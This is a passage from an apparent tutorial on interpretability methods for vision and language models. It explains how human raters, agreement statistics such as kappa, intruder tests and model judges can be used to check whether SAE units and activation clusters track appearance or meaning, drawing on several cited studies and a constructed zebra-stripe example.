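In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues used inspection to suggest which SAE units might respond to misleading cues, and a different method to check. For one photograph from each of seven ImageNet classes, they traced which units contributed most to a vision transformer's answer. They then picked by eye one unit per class that seemed to respond to something other than the object, such as graffiti for freight cars, bird feeders for hummingbirds and eucalyptus for koalas. Earlier research had linked these classes to misleading cues, so they knew roughly what to look for.

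They then switched those units off and measured how well the network's scores separated pictures of the object from pictures that contained only the misleading cue. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, separation rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy stayed at about 85%. The suggestions came from single photographs but held for many others. Like other edits to activations, switching units off doesn't show whether the "graffiti" unit responds to graffiti or to any bright scrawl.

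### What looking catches that measurements miss

Inspecting clusters by hand can reveal properties that nobody thought to measure. Before the reverse-probing study, *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* (Laina, Fong and Vedaldi, 2020) examined clusters from two networks trained without labels. One cluster consisted of images of babies. ImageNet has no label for babies, and the most common label in the cluster was "bassinet", so judging the cluster by its purity score would have suggested that it was a mediocre cluster of furniture.

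Images in other clusters seemed to share felt fabric or a black circle. Dogs clustered by fur, colour, setting, activity and pose more than by breed. Some clusters contained only blurred or grainy photographs. Kim and colleagues likewise found units for watermarks, hands and ripple patterns. A cluster based on watermarks could contain photographs of anything, and object labels and texture statistics averaged over the image would probably both miss a faint line of text.

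Raters sometimes find no rule that explains a cluster. Laina and colleagues, for example, often couldn't say what the images in their least pure clusters had in common. This is a useful result, and raters need a way to report it, because they will usually fill in a name if the form only has a blank for one. The network may still have grouped the images by something people don't notice, such as a camera's noise pattern, so a rater's failure to find a rule doesn't show that there isn't one.

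### A protocol for inspection

The steps below keep suggestion and checking apart:

1. Divide the photographs into two halves, one for writing rules and one for testing them.
2. From each half, draw some members at random, some from the edge of the cluster and some from near its centre. Keep these groups separate.
3. Draw non-members too, some at random and some from just outside the edge. Make a few false clusters out of random images.
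4. Remove anything that reveals the source, including the network, the layer, the labels, the file names and whether a cluster is real.
5. Ask several raters, working alone, to write a rule for each cluster or to answer that they can't find one.
6. Fix the wording. Give the rules to new raters, along with unseen members and non-members in mixed order, and ask which images fit.
7. For each rule, report how many members and non-members fit, how well the raters agreed, and what happened with the false clusters.

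The random members matter most because only they represent the whole cluster. A random sample of 10 members from the constructed cluster has a 34% chance of missing all 20 window blinds, while a sample of 30 has a 3% chance. Edge members, which lie almost as close to another centre, show how far the cluster extends. Central members suggest most clearly what the cluster might represent, but they are also the most misleading guide to its range.

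False clusters, which are random groups of features, provide a baseline for how often raters imagine a common property. If raters confidently describe a third of these groups, a confident description of the real cluster is weak evidence that its members share a property.

How the images are displayed also affects raters' answers. In early layers, a unit may respond at a single patch, and Kim and colleagues found that whole photographs then reveal little about it. For example, the lettering in a photograph of a street sign activated an early unit that they interpret as detecting a stripe pattern. A rater who saw only whole photographs might have called it a text unit. For late layers, raters need the full photograph with the patch marked, because responses can be displaced, as with the "Despair" unit.

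### Agreement between raters

Two raters will agree on some images by luck, especially if one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreements and pₑ is the share expected if each rater kept the same overall proportions but answered at random. Suppose two raters decide whether appearance alone explains each of 40 clusters:

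| | Rater B: appearance is enough | Rater B: it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: appearance is enough | 24 | 6 |
| Rater A: it isn't | 4 | 6 |

The two raters agree on 30 of the 40 clusters, so pₒ is 0.75. Rater A answers "enough" for 75% of the clusters and rater B for 70%, so pₑ is 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30, or 0.60. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or 0.38, well below the raw agreement of 0.75. Fleiss' kappa, the measure used for the cue-conflict images, extends kappa to more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing answers.

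High agreement among raters shows that the instructions were clear and that people perceive the images alike, but not that the raters are right about the network. Raters who all notice the zebras first will agree on "zebras" even if the features respond to stripes. Disagreements are worth re-examining because they often involve clusters that are visual in one part and semantic in another.

### Would an appearance rule be enough?

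It helps to ask raters about appearance first, because once they have thought of an animal, they tend to treat its stripes as part of the animal. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, September 2026), a study of language models, includes this question in its test for meaningful SAE units. In text, the counterpart of a low-level property is a surface cue, such as an exact word, a fixed phrase or a punctuation mark.

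One study sampled 1,000 units at random from each sparse autoencoder (SAE) and gave a language model judge ten passages that strongly activated each unit, each from a different document. A unit passed only if one concept best explained at least six of the passages and no single surface rule was sufficient. In a standard SAE, 17.2% of units passed, compared with 34.8% in an SAE trained on averages over longer stretches of text.

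The word "wait" often appears when someone abandons a plan and tries another, so a unit that seems to detect changes of plan may only detect "wait". To check for this, they also wrote control passages, some describing a change of plan without the usual cue words and others containing cue words without a change of plan. With the cue words removed, the best unit from the SAE trained on longer stretches of text still detected 66% of the changes of plan, while the best units from two SAEs trained on single words or word fragments detected less than 5%. This comparison puts those two SAEs at a disadvantage, because the removed words included some that had activated their units.

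For images, each rater can write two rules. The appearance rule may mention colour, pattern, contrast, outline, blur or position, but no object, place or activity. "Curved dark bands on a light background" is acceptable, but "zebra-like bands" is not, because it refers to an animal. The content rule may mention only what the image depicts. Images of striped sofas and unstriped zebras then serve as controls, like the control passages.

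The constructed cluster shows why the appearance question is needed. A random sample of ten members would contain six or more zebras about 26% of the time. The label "zebra" would then meet the six-passage requirement, and only the appearance question, which asks about surface rules, would rule it out, because all ten patches have stripes.

Appearance rules are harder to write for images than for text, because a researcher can quote a phrase exactly but many textures have no name. Kim and colleagues note that units with an obvious visual pattern can be difficult to describe in words. So a rater may fail to state an appearance rule that exists. A few texture-only images can replace the written rule. If raters can pick out the cluster's members using only those images, appearance is enough to identify them.

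Wang and colleagues scored a written explanation by fixing its wording and having the judge apply it to four passages that activated the unit and four that didn't. The score is 2ab/(a + b), where a is the share of activating passages that the explanation fitted and b is the share of the other passages that it excluded. The score is low if either share is low, so an explanation vague enough to fit every passage scores zero.

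The score depends on which non-members the researcher chooses. Suppose raters call all 200 members of the constructed cluster striped, along with the 55 other patches above the orientation cut-off. Against all 9,800 non-members, "striped" scores 0.997 and "zebra" 0.62. Against only those 55 patches, "striped" excludes none and scores 0, while "zebra" scores 0.61. Stripes distinguish the cluster from the pool almost perfectly but don't explain why some striped patches are in the cluster and others aren't.

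### Whether people can learn a cluster

Laina and colleagues tested whether people could learn a cluster from examples, which avoids having to judge whether a name for it is any good. Each participant saw ten random members of the cluster and two new images, one from the cluster and one from outside it, and chose the new image that fitted better. Random guessing would be right half the time. The researchers asked 20 such questions per cluster, and three participants answered each one.

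The clusters came from SeLa, which forms clusters while it trains, and from k-means on MoCo's activations. Each method produced 3,000 clusters. The researchers tested ten clusters from each of seven levels of purity. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at four of those levels, with the outside image drawn either at random or from the most similar cluster.

| Purity | SeLa, random | SeLa, similar cluster | MoCo, random | MoCo, similar cluster |
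|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 71.8 | 55.3 | 89.8 | 56.8 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 97.2 | 71.8 | 96.5 | 62.5 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 98.0 | 65.3 | 100.0 | 63.5 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 98.8 | 72.2 | 99.2 | 74.8 |

Purity here is 1 minus the ratio of the labels' entropy to its maximum for 1,000 classes, so a mixed cluster scores higher on it than on the share of the most common label. A value of 0.5 corresponds to about 32 equally common labels. People learned clusters just above that level almost as well as real ImageNet classes, on which they scored 99.0%. Some of the mixed labels were probably close relatives, such as breeds of dog. Even so, the result shows that a cluster can match the labels poorly and still be coherent.

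Accuracy was much lower when the outside image came from the most similar cluster than when it was chosen at random. Laina and colleagues attribute this to having three times as many clusters as ImageNet classes, which splits one kind of thing into several clusters. Annotators also agreed less with each other. For SeLa's least pure clusters, Krippendorff's alpha fell from 0.33 with random outside images to 0.07 with similar ones, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

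The score is called "semantic coherence", but a participant who matched the images by colour or texture would do just as well, because a random outside image usually differs from the members in both look and content. Choosing outside images with the same look but different content would separate the two explanations. The results also come from only ten clusters per level. The published confidence intervals, about 4 points either way for the 71.8%, were calculated as if the 600 answers were independent, and the score for another ten clusters could easily differ by more than that.

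### Whether people can describe a cluster

The same questions can test a description of a cluster. Laina and colleagues replaced the ten members with a short phrase. They limited each participant to one question per cluster per day so that nobody could learn the cluster from the questions. Accuracy was usually slightly lower with human-written descriptions than with example images. For ImageNet classes, it was 95.6% with the class name and 99.0% with examples.

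The least pure clusters gave mixed results. For MoCo, accuracy fell from 89.8% with examples to 78.3% with descriptions, so people could see something in those clusters that the descriptions did not convey. For SeLa, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 84.2%. The researchers explain such increases with descriptions like "low quality photo", which state a shared property that people may overlook in ten unrelated pictures. Photo quality concerns only how the pictures look, so a cluster can be easy to describe without being semantic.

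They also tested the descriptions on the network by entering each one into an image search engine, taking ten results, and checking which cluster SeLa assigned them to. For the clusters in the human tests, SeLa assigned only 18% of the images found with human-written descriptions to the described cluster, and ranked that cluster among its top five choices for 34%. Chance would be 0.03% for an exact match, and some of the misses went to near-identical clusters. But a description that lets people pick the right image more than nine times out of ten can still be a poor guide to where the network puts new images.

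### Intruder tests of concept vectors

An intruder test doesn't require a name or description. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) used one in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* on directions found by clustering. For each neuron they studied in a late layer of Inception V3, an image classifier, they clustered the 100 images that activated it most. They then averaged the activation vectors in each cluster to get a direction, which they call a concept vector. One neuron responded to both apples and sports, and the method separated the two.

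Eight people, three of them specialists, each answered four questions. For each question, they had to pick the one image of five that came from a different concept vector, which usually belonged to the same neuron. All 32 answers were correct, compared with about six expected by guessing. The researchers used the first eight neurons in the layer and chose images at random to avoid picking favorable examples.

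The perfect score supports the claim that the images in each set had a common theme. But an apple among sports photographs differs in colour, shape, texture and subject, and people could have used any of these to pick it out. Another neuron's images formed a single cluster of elliptical things from many categories. People could also recognise these as a set, although they have no common subject. Four questions are too few to show how the method performs on other neurons.

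Participants also agreed with the researchers' labels for four sets of images in 31 of 32 answers (97%). Agreement with a suggested label is weak evidence for it, because someone shown apples and the word "apples" has little reason to disagree. When the researchers synthesised images to activate the two directions as strongly as possible, the images for the apple direction showed round shapes with a hollow for the stalk, and the sports direction seemed to respond to large green squares like playing fields. The label "sports" fits the photographs well, but the synthetic images suggest that the direction might represent grass.

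### Annotating 6,600 vision transformer units

Small studies of chosen examples can't show how common each kind of unit is. Kim and colleagues annotated about 6,600 SAE units, 200 per layer in three vision transformers (CLIP, DINOv2 and one trained on class labels). They sorted the units into 11 categories, including line, shape, colour, texture, object, background and position, with separate categories for units that responded to several unrelated things and for units they couldn't interpret.

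Units for colour and line were most common in early layers, and units for objects became more common later. All three networks followed a similar pattern. One unit in a middle layer responded to the foreheads of animals that looked quite different. Other units in the middle layers were hard to interpret, and some turned out to respond to vanishing points or the gap between two objects.

To test whether SAE units were easier to interpret than neurons, the researchers mixed the two and rated 640 displays per layer as "yes", "maybe" or "no" without knowing which was which. Sixteen students with no background in the field also rated displays, spending about two hours each. Both groups rated SAE units as more interpretable in every layer. Because the raters didn't know the source and most had no stake in the method, these ratings are stronger evidence than the categories, which the researchers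 assigned themselves. They refined the annotations by cross-checking and acknowledge that some subjectivity remains. Cross-checking produces agreed labels but doesn't show how often the annotators initially disagreed.

The categories also don't show whether a unit responds to appearance or meaning. "Object" covers any concrete thing that appears consistently, including sky and ground, so annotators could label a unit that responds to smooth blue areas "sky" and count it as an object. A unit for gravel would fit both "texture" and "object". Annotators also saw class labels, which helped them interpret late layers but may have encouraged them to think of objects. The growing share of object units therefore shows that units in later layers respond more consistently to things people can name. Asking whether a surface rule explains each unit's responses would show how many can be explained only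 by meaning.

### How inspection misleads

The most common mistake is to look only at the strongest examples. Klindt and colleagues used an automatic test that predicts which of two images excites a unit more. They based it on a test in which people made the same choice after seeing the nine images that excited the unit most and the nine that excited it least. When they drew the two images from less extreme parts of the unit's range, the automatic test's accuracy fell on all three of their similarity measures. The top nine images show what excites the unit most, but they are less informative about its weaker responses.

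In the constructed cluster, the zebras might be packed tightly around the centre. The ten patches closest to the centre could then all be zebras, and a researcher who looked only at those would miss the shirts. Sampling a few images from each tenth of the range of distances avoids this, and the same method works for the range of a unit's responses.

Another mistake is to name a cluster after the most familiar object. Laina and colleagues built an automatic system to summarise captions, and it called the felt cluster "tennis ball" and the black-circle cluster "cup of coffee". They note that captioning data rarely describe textures and patterns, the same bias that affects automatic naming tools. People have a similar bias, since "dogs" comes to mind faster than "short brown fur in soft light". A quick remedy is to ask which two members fit the name worst.

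People also assume that a cluster is semantic because its images look coherent. A page of similar animals seems to need no further explanation unless it includes exceptions, such as the pianos and cars that turned up with the four-limbed animals in the monkey study. Raters should therefore see the odd members, so researchers shouldn't delete them as outliers before the inspection. O'Mahony and colleagues dropped clusters of fewer than five images, which removed three pictures dominated by a net-like pattern from the neuron for apples and sports. Those pictures may have been noise, or a sign that the neuron responds partly to texture.

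### Model judges

Human raters are slow and expensive. Klindt and colleagues adapted their test from a study that cost about $12,000. AI models can now judge thousands of clusters. In one test on clusters of a language model's activations, an AI model received 20 text snippets from one cluster and 20 decoys, each from a different cluster, and had to identify the real set. It was right about 97% of the time, compared with 79% when the real sets came from SAE units.

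A score of 97% shows that the clusters have some recognisable regularity, but that regularity could be as simple as a repeated word. Some clusters consisted largely of a single word, such as "in", and a judge could identify those without understanding the snippets. Similarly, a judge could separate a striped set of images from a mixed set by orientation alone. The score could be evidence of shared meaning only if the decoys shared the clusters' suspected surface property.

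The comparison with SAE units was also uneven. With the coarsest clustering, each cluster had about 161,000 candidate snippets, so the best 20 were the top 0.01%. Each SAE unit had about 39 candidates, so its best 20 were about half of them and included many weak responses. The clusters may have scored higher than the SAE units because the judge saw purer examples of them.

Even with a better question, the judge still needs checking. Wang and colleagues hid the type of SAE and the strength of each response, which guards against favouritism but doesn't help if the judge misses surface patterns. In vision, the perceptual similarity measure that Klindt and colleagues tested matched people's choices best in a network's early layers, with a score of up to 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. It did less well in later layers, where reliability matters most.

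A researcher can test a judge on groups with known answers before using it. These could include photographs that people labelled "striped", drawings and photographs of one kind of animal, and random images. The judge should call the striped photographs visual, identify the animal across the mixed styles, and report no rule for the random group. Human raters can then make a few hundred of the same decisions, and kappa can measure how well they agree with the judge. Reversing the order of the images is also useful, since a judge that changes its answer isn't responding only to their content.

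### Two kinds of intruder in the striped cluster

In the constructed example, raters see four random members of the cluster and one patch from outside it, and try to pick the one that doesn't belong. A rater who guesses would be right 20% of the time, averaging 12 correct answers over 60 trials with an SD of √(60 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 3.1.

| Intruder | Found, of 60 | Expected by chance | Distance from chance |
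|---|---|---|---|
| Same kinds of object, no stripes | 51 (85%) | 12 | 12.6 SDs |
| New kind of object, striped | 15 (25%) | 12 | 1.0 SD |

Raters nearly always notice a plain shirt placed among the cluster's members but rarely notice a striped deckchair, although no member shows one. Guessing alone would produce 15 or more correct answers on the deckchairs about one time in five. The true rate of correct answers could be anywhere from about 15% to 38%, so raters may still be slightly better than guessing at spotting the deckchairs.

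A few of those 15 successes probably came from trials where all four cluster members were zebras, which makes the deckchair obvious. About 4% of random sets of four contain only zebras, which would be two or three of the 60 trials. If raters found the deckchair every time in those trials and guessed in the rest, they would get about 14 right. The SD of 3.1 is also right only if the trials are independent. If six raters all saw the same ten sets, one conspicuous deckchair could add five or six correct answers.

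The results fit a low-level explanation, because the members look alike but share no subject that raters can use. Two further sets of trials would strengthen this conclusion. The first would use a boldly checked shirt instead of a plain one. A plain shirt differs from the members in contrast as well as in stripes, so the checked shirt would show whether raters are looking for stripes or for any strong pattern. The second would show raters four zebras and a striped shirt. If they find the shirt nearly every time, stripes don't simply distract them from what the patches show.

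The network leaves these deckchairs outside the cluster, even though raters mostly can't tell them from members. The stripes may differ in width or curvature, which people ignore when searching for an odd object. To find the difference, raters could compare striped members with striped non-members side by side, write down any difference they see, and test it on new pairs.

A researcher who knows which nine plain zebras stayed in the cluster will look harder for leftover stripes in them than in the 81 that left. Raters should therefore see all 90 images in mixed order, without knowing which stayed, and mark any stripes they find. If leftover stripes are much more common among the nine, incomplete repainting is the likely reason they stayed. If stripes are equally rare in both groups, something else in the nine images, such as the outline of the animal, may be keeping them in the cluster.
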